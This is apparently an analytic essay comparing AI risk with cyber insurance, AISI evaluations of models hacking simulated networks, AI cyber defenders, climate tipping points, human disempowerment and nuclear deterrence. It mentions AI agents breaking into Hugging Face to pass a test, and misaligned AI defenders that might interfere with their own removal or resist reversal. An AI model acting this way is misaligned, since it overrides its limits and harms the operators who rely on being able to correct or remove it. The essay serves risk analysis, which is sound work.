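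Insurance covers ordinary attacks better than events like NotPetya. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in any given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, its payments will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. Now suppose half of each customer's risk comes from a single event that would hit all of them. The expected payment is still $10 million a year, but about once in 200 years the insurer will owe $1 billion.

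Insurers responded to this danger by limiting what they cover. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion for NotPetya, and its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the insurers still in dispute settled in 2024. By then, the Lloyd's insurance market in London had told its members to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. The largest correlated losses therefore fall on the victims, or on governments that choose to help them.

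### How defenders absorbed earlier tools

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan cite automated bug-finding programs as a precedent for AI hacking. They explain that defenders could use these programs more effectively than attackers because defenders had deeper access to the systems being tested. For example, a company can search its own source code, while an outsider may see only the finished product. The company can also fix a flaw for all its customers with one patch, which makes knowledge of the flaw less useful to attackers wherever the patch is installed.

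They admit that the balance between attack and defence was "completely upset" for a brief period when malicious programs first spread by themselves across networks. The Melissa virus overwhelmed email systems in 1999. Within ten minutes of its release in January 2003, the Slammer worm had infected most of the machines it could reach, although Microsoft had issued a patch six months earlier. Microsoft did not turn on the Windows firewall by default until 2004. Defenders thus needed about five years to adapt, which is brief only by historical standards. NotPetya showed in 2017 that worms could still cause great damage.

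The precedent also covers only part of what AI can now do. Older bug-finding programs mostly report that something has gone wrong, and a skilled person has to work out whether the flaw can be exploited and plan an attack around it. The shortage of such people limited attackers more than their tools did. An AI system that can carry out the whole attack partly removes this limit, while defenders still have to install patches across thousands of organisations, which is their slowest task.

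### AI capability tests in 2026

Like METR, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates models' time horizons, but for hacking tasks and at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that these time horizons were doubling every eight months, a rate at which they would nearly triple in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which would make them nearly six times as long after a year.

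Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI could not tell by how much. Its suite had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time, even though AISI had limited how much text the models could process. AISI does not know whether the two models mark a new, faster trend.

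AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to combine many steps into one attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Results on AISI's ranges improved quickly during 2026:

| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
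| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower, based on industrial equipment | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

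With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six successes could easily be chance. The Zero Energy result is harder to dismiss. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range's designers strengthened its security and did not plant a route for an attacker to find. The range took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The model's median run took longer, 15.4 hours, and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026).

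The test left out some obstacles that real attackers would face. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. Some standard Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

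### Whether attackers or defenders gained more

AI companies have tried to favour defenders by giving them the strongest models first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Cyber in a limited preview for security professionals. For more widely released models, OpenAI relies partly on refusals. Its *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests it did not refuse still leave openings for a persistent attacker.

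The head start is also short. Haigh cites AISI's finding that models anyone can download are four to six months behind the leading models, and expects some to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Six months is enough time for a software company to write many patches and for careful customers to install them, but at the patching speeds Verizon measured, a substantial minority of organisations would still be exposed. Kapoor and Narayanan say restricted access and grants for defenders are not enough on their own, and want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids that cannot afford it.

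Defenders have found more flaws. Horne said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and that the maintainers of Linux, the system behind most internet servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin adds in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster and more cheaply.

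Neither trend shows whether attackers or defenders are ahead. A thousand patches may mean that Linux is becoming safer or that it had far more flaws than anyone thought, and patches protect only the people who install them. The NCSC's statement gives no total for AI-assisted attacks.

Drew Breunig, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), concludes that a defender must spend more on finding flaws with AI than attackers will spend on exploiting them. This is too pessimistic for widely used software, because thousands of users can share the cost of one search and all benefit from the fix. Breunig's conclusion fits an organisation's own network better, since nobody else will pay to check how a particular hospital has set up its computers. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, the NCSC expects a similar divide, with well-resourced organisations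 gaining most from AI-enabled defence while those with old technology fall behind. So far, AI seems to have widened the gap between strong and weak defenders more clearly than it has favoured attack or defence overall.

### Why societies tolerate the losses

Societies can live with insecure computers because several conditions usually hold, though each has exceptions:

| Condition | Why it usually holds | Exception |
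|---|---|---|
| Losses are bounded | Organisations run different systems, and most attacks hit only a few of them | NotPetya |
| Victims can restore their systems to a trusted state | They have clean software and backups | Stolen secrets, which no backup can make secret again |
| Attackers mostly want money | A victim has to survive in order to pay | Sabotage by governments |
| Trusted people and tools do the repair | Victims can usually tell their own staff and suppliers from the intruder | A 2020 update from the company SolarWinds, in which Russian spies had hidden a way into customers' networks |

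A cyber attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026 illustrates these conditions. The department shut down online services as a precaution, then restored them in stages. The system for universal credit, a benefit with 8.4 million recipients, was back within about a week. The department kept making about 2.5 million payments a day, according to LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*, and had found no evidence of lost data. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI appeared to have enabled the attack, but this was not a completed forensic finding, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

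If criminals are the ones using AI, all four conditions can still hold, though under more strain. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. More frequent attacks would make restoring systems more expensive but not impossible, so this is a difference in degree.

### When the defender is the AI system

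Defenders are also handing work to AI. The British government has used frontier models to search its own code for flaws, and plans a national automated defence system called Cyber Shield (techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes both). Defenders could not trust these systems if training had given them unintended aims or if someone had tampered with them.

A ransomware gang limits the damage it does because it wants its victims to be able to pay. An AI system might also have no reason to destroy anything, but its operators could not rely on a desire for money to limit the damage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, so nobody could have paid them to stop.

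Losses would stay bounded only if organisations used different AI defenders or could work without one. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. It was an accident involving one trusted tool, and technicians could remove the faulty file. A few AI models defending most large organisations would create the same kind of shared weakness, but a misaligned model might interfere with its own removal.

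Restoration would be harder still, because a fault that entered during training may also be in the earlier versions of a model, even though an organisation can easily reinstall them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that ordinary disclosure and patching suit AI built for a specific use, such as medical diagnosis. They think patching is not enough for general-purpose models, because developers cannot remove a dangerous ability without fully retraining the model. Developers can make a model refuse more requests, as OpenAI did with Astra, but the model keeps the ability.

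Computer scientists have faced a simpler version of this problem. In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, showed that a compiler, the tool that turns the code a programmer writes into a working program, could secretly add a back door to the programs it built. It could also pass this behavior on to new versions of itself, so reading the code would not reveal the back door. David A. Wheeler later developed a way to detect such a compiler by rebuilding it with the help of an independent one and checking that the results match exactly. AI defenders have no direct equivalent of this check, because two honest models asked to repair the same flaw will usually write different patches.

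People can still check an AI system's repairs without trusting the system. Ordinary tests can show that a patch closes the original flaw and that the program still works, but they cannot rule out new flaws. Reviewing a thousand patches a month at two hours each would occupy about 13 full-time experts. The largest software projects could hire that many, but a hospital could not hire enough to review the patches from all its suppliers. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, which leaves less time to review each fix.

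An organisation that keeps offline backups, conventional security tools and staff who can use them could switch off a suspect AI defender and rebuild its network, at some expense. An organisation that has given these up would have to rely on the suspect system to check whether the rebuilt network was clean. For that organisation the risk would differ in kind, because restoring a network requires backups, tools and staff that can be trusted.

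## Irreversible loss: climate tipping points and loss of control over AI

A company with clean backups can rebuild its network after an attack, but some losses last whatever anyone does afterwards. People call losses irreversible for different reasons. A loss may be physically impossible to undo, like the extinction of a species, or it may be possible to undo but too costly. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that bringing warming back down to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century. At $100 a tonne, far less than removal by machine costs today, this would cost $32 trillion.

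Finally, a change that would be easy to undo may still last because nobody who wants to undo it has the power. A dictator could restore free elections by signing a decree, but voters cannot make him sign it. Cheaper technology may eventually make carbon removal affordable, but it does not help people who have lost power and may strengthen whoever holds it.

### How a system tips

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system moves to a new state by its own feedbacks. The standard model is

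dx/dt = r + x − x³,

where x is the state of the system, r is the outside pressure on it, such as warming, and dx/dt is how fast the state changes. The units are arbitrary. When r is 0, the system can rest at x = −1 or x = 1, and it returns there after a small disturbance. It can also balance at x = 0, but only as a ball balances on top of a hill.

Suppose the system rests at x = −1 and r slowly rises. The resting point rises to about −0.58 as r reaches 0.385, and until then lowering r would undo the whole change. Above 0.385 the lower resting point no longer exists, and x climbs to about 1.15. If r then falls back to 0, the system stays in the upper state, at x = 1. It returns to the lower state only once r falls below −0.385. Undoing the change therefore takes a much larger reduction in pressure than preventing it would have.

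The jump also takes time. If r rises suddenly from 0 to 0.5 and stays there, x needs about five units of time to rise from −1 past 0. The system returns to −1 if r drops back to 0 before then, but continues to 1 if r drops later. A unit of time might be a few years for a coral reef and centuries for an ice sheet, so a temporary overshoot is most dangerous for systems that respond quickly.

### Ice sheets, corals and the Atlantic circulation

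The world has warmed by about 1.4°C since pre-industrial times. The estimates below for corals and for the Amazon's threshold come from Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*, part of a 2025 scientific assessment. The other thresholds and the timescales come from a 2022 review by David Armstrong McKay and colleagues.

| System | Threshold (range) | Time for the change to play out |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2°C (1–1.5°C) | About 10 years |
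| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3°C) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1–3°C) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) |
| Amazon rainforest, with continued land clearing | 1.5–2°C | 100 years (50–200) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C (1.4–8°C) | 50 years (15–300) |

As Greenland's ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. The sheet holds enough water to raise sea level by about seven metres. Chris Stokes and colleagues argued in 2025 that the safe limit of warming for the polar ice sheets is probably nearer 1°C than 1.5°C. If so, the world has already passed it, but the ice responds slowly enough to leave time to cool the planet again before most of Greenland's ice has gone.

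Corals have no such delay. Between 2023 and 2025, ocean heat put more than 80% of the world's reefs under enough stress to cause bleaching, in which corals expel the algae that feed them. Global Tipping Points estimates that reefs are more than 99% likely to tip even if warming stabilises at 1.5°C. The scientists themselves are less blunt than a 2025 headline from Science Media Centre España, *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return*. They think functioning reefs could still survive at a meaningful scale if warming falls back below 1.2°C after a short overshoot, and eventually to 1°C.

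The Atlantic circulation is the most disputed case. It carries warm, salty water north, where the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Salt helps the water sink by making it denser, so when the current weakens and brings less salt north, it weakens further.

Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) argue in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* that the usual 4°C threshold for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation may be the wrong sort of estimate, because collapse also depends on how fast the climate warms. In their climate model, the circulation survived 5.5°C of warming when carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year. When it rose by 2.5 or 5 parts per million a year, the collapse began at about 2°C. The actual rise is about 2.6 parts per million a year. Under fast warming, the northern surface water becomes lighter more quickly than the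 water below and stops sinking. Slow warming gives the deep ocean time to adjust, while stronger evaporation and reduced sea-ice melt keep the surface salty.

The slow simulation ran for 1,750 years, so it shows that speed matters but doesn't identify a safe speed that governments could realistically aim for. The result also depends on a large amount of fresh water that the researchers added to the model's Atlantic because they think the model is otherwise too stable. When they added less, the circulation recovered in a middle scenario where it had previously collapsed.

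Other model results are more reassuring. Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, examined 34 models in which carbon dioxide abruptly quadrupled. The circulation weakened by between 20% and 81% but never collapsed. Winds around Antarctica kept drawing deep water to the surface, so an equal amount had to sink elsewhere. Sinking in the Pacific could not fully balance this, so some water continued to sink in the Atlantic. Baker and colleagues conclude that a collapse this century is unlikely.

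Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. In an *Author Correction* (2025), Baker and colleagues define it as a flow below 6 million cubic metres a second. In the simulations by van Westen and colleagues, the collapse begins about a century before the flow falls that low. The circulation could therefore start to collapse in 2060 and still not count as collapsed in 2100 under Baker and colleagues' definition.

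tportal's *Zbogom blagoj europskoj klimi*, a Croatian news report, describes another study that separates the two dates. From 21 simulations, its researchers estimate a 10–23% chance that a collapse is already unavoidable. On average it followed 84 years after the point of no return. Baker called the study valuable but cautioned that its model has limitations and that researchers need to compare several models. The IPCC has medium confidence that no abrupt collapse will happen before 2100, according to Neves (2026), in *Corrente do Atlântico pode colapsar com aquecimento de 2°C, alerta estudo*. Its judgement does not rule out a commitment before 2100 to a later collapse. The oceanographer Femke de Jong, whom Bicer (2026) cites in *Gulf Stream collapse could depend on rate of warming, scientists warn*, said the effects could last for centuries even if carbon dioxide returned to its pre-industrial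 level.

### What governments did about ozone and carbon

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

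Few companies made CFCs, and they soon had substitutes to sell. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. The treaty shows that governments can stop a slow, invisible harm, but the ozone layer could recover once they did, because CFCs slowly break down and sunlight keeps making new ozone.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers a much larger part of the economy and has achieved less. Projections of warming this century have fallen from 3–3.5°C since its adoption, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. In its October 2026 assessment, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) expects 2.8°C under current policies, 2.6°C if countries fulfil their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets, as Mail & Guardian reports.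 Emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 but have grown by only 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The agreement is only partly responsible for this progress, because solar and wind power became cheap faster than almost anyone predicted, though public subsidies in several countries helped lower their cost.

The outlook has also worsened in a year. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* put warming under the pledges at only 2.3–2.5°C. In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*, a co-author of the new assessment blames the American withdrawal from the agreement and upward revisions of past emissions.

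UNEP has given up on keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. Its best remaining scenario peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Emissions would have to fall 45% by 2035, but the pledges would cut them by 11–15%. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's text, puts the gap in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes a year, more than a quarter of current emissions. Every five years of emissions at the current rate adds about 0.1°C to the peak.

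Governments have therefore responded to a known, slow and partly irreversible harm, but mostly only as fast as alternatives became affordable, and scientific thresholds have influenced them less. The 1.5°C limit is already above the central estimate of the tipping point for corals, and when the world could no longer stay below that limit, UNEP began to measure the gap against an overshoot scenario. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticises UNEP's separate report on overshoot for neglecting solutions such as phasing out fossil fuels. It is sensible to measure against a reachable target, but a limit puts little pressure on governments if it is moved each time they miss it.

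### How human disempowerment could lock in

Even if climate policy fails for 30 years, voters and governments can still change course. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a gradual loss of human influence to AI would remove that ability, because people would need that influence to reverse the loss.

Kulveit and colleagues say that states widened access to schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in educating their people and democracy followed about two generations later. Once AI does most of the work and provides most of the revenue, they argue, a government loses less by withdrawing those rights.

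Even totalitarian rulers have had to worry about revolt, the last resort of their citizens. AI surveillance could let a government predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the state. Statutes that AI systems draft and interpret may also be too complex for citizens to challenge without an AI system of their own. People might still vote, but the results could have less and less influence on important decisions.

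These predictions are based on incentives, and the evidence from oil-rich states, the closest precedent, is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and still is, so strong institutions can evidently survive a large government income that does not come from taxing citizens. But Norway is only a partial test, because its government still needs Norwegians as workers, officials and soldiers.

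### Whether resistance would weaken too

Jedlička objects that such accounts leave out organised resistance, which would act as a balancing feedback by slowing the change instead of reinforcing it. He expects resistance to AI to be stronger than earlier revolts against machines because many of the people AI displaces will be skilled professionals who know how to organise. People also tend to fight back when they feel someone is taking away a freedom they value. Some opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt training data.

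His most original point is that if enough people believe machines are about to overtake them, their reaction could redirect the technology before that happens. He calls such a break a "social singularity". It would make the prediction of disempowerment self-defeating, like a warning of a bank's failure that prompts the bank to raise capital in time.

The charge of omission is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution and argue that AI would make both less effective. The disagreement is over whether resistance would remain effective as people lost influence. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works because a company needs its customers' money. Mass protest depends partly on police and soldiers who may refuse to fire. Automation weakens all three. Sabotage of data centres does not depend on the value of anyone's labour, though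 automated security would make it harder. Rival governments and divided elites could also stop the process, but they might keep the power for themselves.

A simple model shows why this disagreement matters. Let H be the share of their original influence that people still hold. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that competition removes 3.2 percentage points of influence a year and resistance wins back 0.2 × H × (1 − H) a year. The factor 1 − H represents grievance, which grows as people lose influence, and the factor H represents their means to act on it.

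Starting from full influence, people lose influence until H falls to 80%, where resistance restores exactly as much as competition removes (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032). This is the balancing feedback Jedlička has in mind. But if a crisis pushes H below 20%, resistance restores less than competition removes, and H keeps falling. If competition removes more than five points a year, resistance cannot stop the decline at any level of H. Once H is down to 5%, people would regain influence only if competition removed less than about one point a year, although they could earlier withstand three times as much.

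This is another tipping point, and it exists only because people lose the means to resist as they lose influence. If resistance wins back 0.2 × (1 − H), so that people keep those means even as their influence falls, influence settles at 84% and recovers from any shock. The case for irreversibility therefore depends on how much of the power of strikes, votes and protests comes from people being needed. The history of machine-breaking suggests that a good deal of it does. The machine-breakers won little, but later British workers gained far more through unions and the vote, when employers needed their labour and the state needed their taxes and military service.

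Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, since the fact that some past societies corrected themselves doesn't guarantee that people facing cognitively superior AI will do the same. His argument is therefore strongest for the early years, when people still have most of their leverage. But according to Kulveit and colleagues, growth and good public services could leave people with little to protest about during those years.

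### Warning signs, thresholds and speed

Climate scientists can watch temperatures, bleaching and ice loss directly. Some systems also give a statistical warning, because they recover from small disturbances more slowly as they approach a tipping point. In the model dx/dt = r + x − x³, a small disturbance fades about four times more slowly at r = 0.357, near the tipping point, than at r = 0. But these signs are hard to interpret. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that several statistical indicators suggest the Atlantic circulation is approaching a tipping point, yet the circulation did not collapse in any of their 34 models.

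There is no long record of human influence to show what normal recovery looks like. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much widely consumed culture people still create. These indicators could show a trend, but nobody knows what value would be dangerous, and there is no estimated range for it. The Atlantic circulation's tipping point is estimated at 1.4°C to 8°C of warming, and even that range is almost too wide to guide policy.

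Speed makes this ignorance more dangerous. Ice sheets change over centuries, which leaves time to reconsider, while AI developers replace their models within months. The Atlantic simulations also suggest that a system can fail under rapid change when it would have survived the same total change made more slowly. Societies may be sensitive to pace in the same way. Schools, unions and courts have adapted to new technologies over decades, and a regulator who watched only for a fixed level of automation would miss the danger of reaching it too quickly.

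Companies that sell fossil fuels have often opposed climate policy, and AI companies and governments that had gained power from AI would have similar reasons to resist a reversal. Jedlička expects employees, suppliers and others who depend on the industry to join them in an "AI-loyalist" bloc. Unlike greenhouse gases, misaligned AI systems might themselves resist.

Manjana Milkoreit of the University of Oslo, quoted by the Stockholm Resilience Centre (2025), says tipping points need new forms of governance as well as reforms of existing institutions. AI is harder to govern than the climate because it lacks thresholds and changes faster, but these are differences in degree. AI would differ in kind if people lost the power to act on what they learned, because every climate policy assumes that later governments can correct the mistakes of earlier ones.

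### The value of waiting

When a choice is irreversible, keeping it open has a value of its own, which economists call option value. Suppose a government is deciding whether to hand essential services to AI. The switch brings a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second, it has an 80% chance of bringing another 10 and a 20% chance of causing a loss of 60. The government will learn which to expect by the start of the second period.

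| Choice | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch now, with no way back | 10 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 | 6 |
| Wait, then switch only if it is safe | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Switch now, with a way back | 10 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 18 |

Switching irreversibly now has a positive expected value, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting is still better, because the government can avoid the bad outcome once it learns of it. With these pay-offs, waiting is better whenever the chance of harm is above one in six.

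The advantage disappears if the government learns nothing while it waits. Some effects of AI may appear only once many people use it, in which case the government could learn more from a trial in one region than from a delay. A trial would show whether an AI system makes mistakes in hospitals, but probably not how a whole country's politics changes when the state no longer needs its workers. Waiting may also leave the government with no choice in the second period if rival states switch first and gain enough power to dictate terms.

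For climate policy, the same reasoning can point towards acting sooner. A government that delays cutting emissions narrows its options, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the meantime. Delay lets it avoid building power stations it may later regret, but replacing a power station is easier than restoring an ice sheet.

In the example, the best choice is to switch now and keep a way back. This is worth 18, compared with 8 for waiting, so the government should be willing to pay up to 10 to keep a way back. The money might go toward training staff to work without AI and maintaining older systems. It would be wasted if, by the second period, the people harmed by the switch could no longer make the government reverse it.

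## Nuclear deterrence: managing a risk without trial and error

No government could undo a large nuclear war. Reactor engineers and bank supervisors rewrite their rules after each failure, but a full nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would kill tens of millions of people within hours and might leave nobody able to apply the lessons. The only nuclear attacks, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, came when only the United States had the bomb. Since the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, the nuclear powers have relied on deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by threatening severe retaliation. Deterrence is the closest precedent for managing the risk of an AI catastrophe too severe to learn from.

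### How deterrence works

Suppose a government hopes to gain G from an attack, and its victim would retaliate with probability p, doing damage C. The government should hold back if p × C is larger than G. If G is 50 and C is 1,000, even a 10% chance of retaliation means an expected loss of 100, twice the hoped-for gain. Nuclear retaliation is so destructive that the threat of it can deter even an attacker who doubts the victim will carry it out.

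The size of C depends on how many weapons survive a first strike. If a country has 400 missiles in silos and an attacker can destroy 95% of them, 20 are left to fire back. If the attacker can destroy them all, the country can't retaliate, and in a crisis each side will be tempted to strike first. Nuclear powers therefore hide some of their weapons, especially in submarines. The Modern War Institute at West Point has published an analysis of whether advanced AI could find submarines by their wakes or by tiny changes in water temperature. According to the analysis, AI is likely to help with decoys and concealment as well, so an advantage in either finding or hiding submarines may not last long.

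Deterrence also requires an opponent who can be identified and wants to survive. Radar and satellites show where a missile came from, and the government that launched it has a capital and a population to lose. A terrorist group with a smuggled bomb might have no known location and no wish to survive.

Even opponents who want to avoid nuclear war can start one by mistake, so they need ways to talk. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. They later added centres, staffed around the clock, that exchange notices of missile launches. American officials used theirs on 11 September 2001 to reassure the Kremlin that the US military alert was not aimed at Russia, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026). Arms control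 treaties limit the weapons, and inspections let each side check the other's numbers instead of arming for the worst case.

### Near misses and the argument about luck

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. After 13 days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Fear of war made both leaders cautious, as deterrence theory predicts, but they did not control everything their forces did. This incident and three later ones are among the best documented:

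| Date | What happened | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1962 | American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine, unaware that it had a nuclear torpedo | By some accounts the captain wanted to fire, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, talked him out of it |
| 9 November 1979 | Training data showing a huge Soviet attack appeared on American warning screens | Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed nothing |
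| 26 September 1983 | Sunlight reflected from clouds led a Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have used more missiles |
| 25 January 1995 | Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile. Norway had given notice, but it had not reached them | They tracked the rocket until it was clearly not heading for Russia |

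The political scientist Scott Sagan searched American military records for such incidents to see which of two theories they fitted, and published the results in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One theory holds that organisations can run dangerous technology safely if they have enough backups, training and discipline. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are complicated and leave little time to correct a mistake.

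Sagan concluded that the records fitted Perrow's theory better. During the Cuban crisis, an alarm meant to protect the weapons created a danger. A guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan also found that commanders often treated close calls as proof that their safeguards worked, and so learned little from them.

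Kenneth Waltz, who debated Sagan for years, replied that deterrence doesn't need flawless organisations. He argued that leaders who face destruction become very careful, and that no accident has led to nuclear war. Todd La Porte, who studied organisations with unusually good safety records, objected that Sagan had misrepresented his group's work, which described how such organisations avoid accidents but didn't promise that they always would.

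Some of these incidents ended safely because the system worked, and others owed more to luck. In 1979 the system deserves the credit, since independent sensors exposed the error as their designers intended. In 1962 it was luck that Arkhipov was aboard that submarine and not one of the others on the same mission. Petrov's case is harder to judge. His superiors might also have dismissed a warning of five missiles, so it is an exaggeration to say that he alone prevented a war, but a different officer might have made war more likely.

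### What 77 years without nuclear war can show

If the chance of nuclear war is r each year, the probability of n years without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. For the 77 years since 1949:

| Annual chance of nuclear war | Probability of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 4% | 4% | 98% |

Seventy-seven years without nuclear war rule out only annual rates above about 4%, at 95% confidence. Someone who initially thought rates of 0.1% and 1% equally likely should now give the lower rate a probability of two-thirds (0.93 ÷ (0.93 + 0.46)). The record therefore does little to settle whether nuclear war is likely in the next century.

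The calculation assumes a constant rate, although the danger was higher in October 1962 than in a quiet year. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. A record without nuclear war limits how high the average risk is likely to have been over the whole period, but it is weaker evidence about a future with three large nuclear powers instead of two.

The evidence available to survivors is weaker still, because some wars would leave nobody to study the record. If many copies of the world each faced a 4% annual risk of nuclear war, about 4% of them would have had no such war after 77 years. In an extreme case, nine wars in ten would leave nobody able to study the question. People would then remain to study it in the 4% of worlds without a war and in a tenth of the other 96%. Of the worlds with such people, 31% would have had no nuclear war, so a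 clean record would no longer exclude an annual risk of 4%.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Some philosophers reject the correction, arguing that our existence is evidence that the risk was low and that this evidence cancels the correction out. The correction is small for nuclear war, since most such wars would leave many survivors, but it would matter more for an AI catastrophe that killed everyone.

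Another way to estimate the rate is to study near misses, much as American regulators study reactor incidents that could have led to core damage. Suppose there have been ten serious near misses since 1949. If each had a 5% chance of leading to war, the annual risk was about 0.65%. A 0.5% chance would make it about 0.065%. Sagan and his critics disagree mainly about how likely a near miss is to lead to war, and nobody can measure that by leaving false alarms uncorrected to see what happens.

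AI has a much shorter record. About four years of mass chatbot use without a catastrophe rule out only annual risks above 53%, and even that limit holds only if the risk stays constant while the models improve.

### Arms control without inspections

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Both sides said they were still keeping to the limits, but *No limits, no inspections* (Fox News, 2026) describes the system for checking this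 as having become largely dormant.

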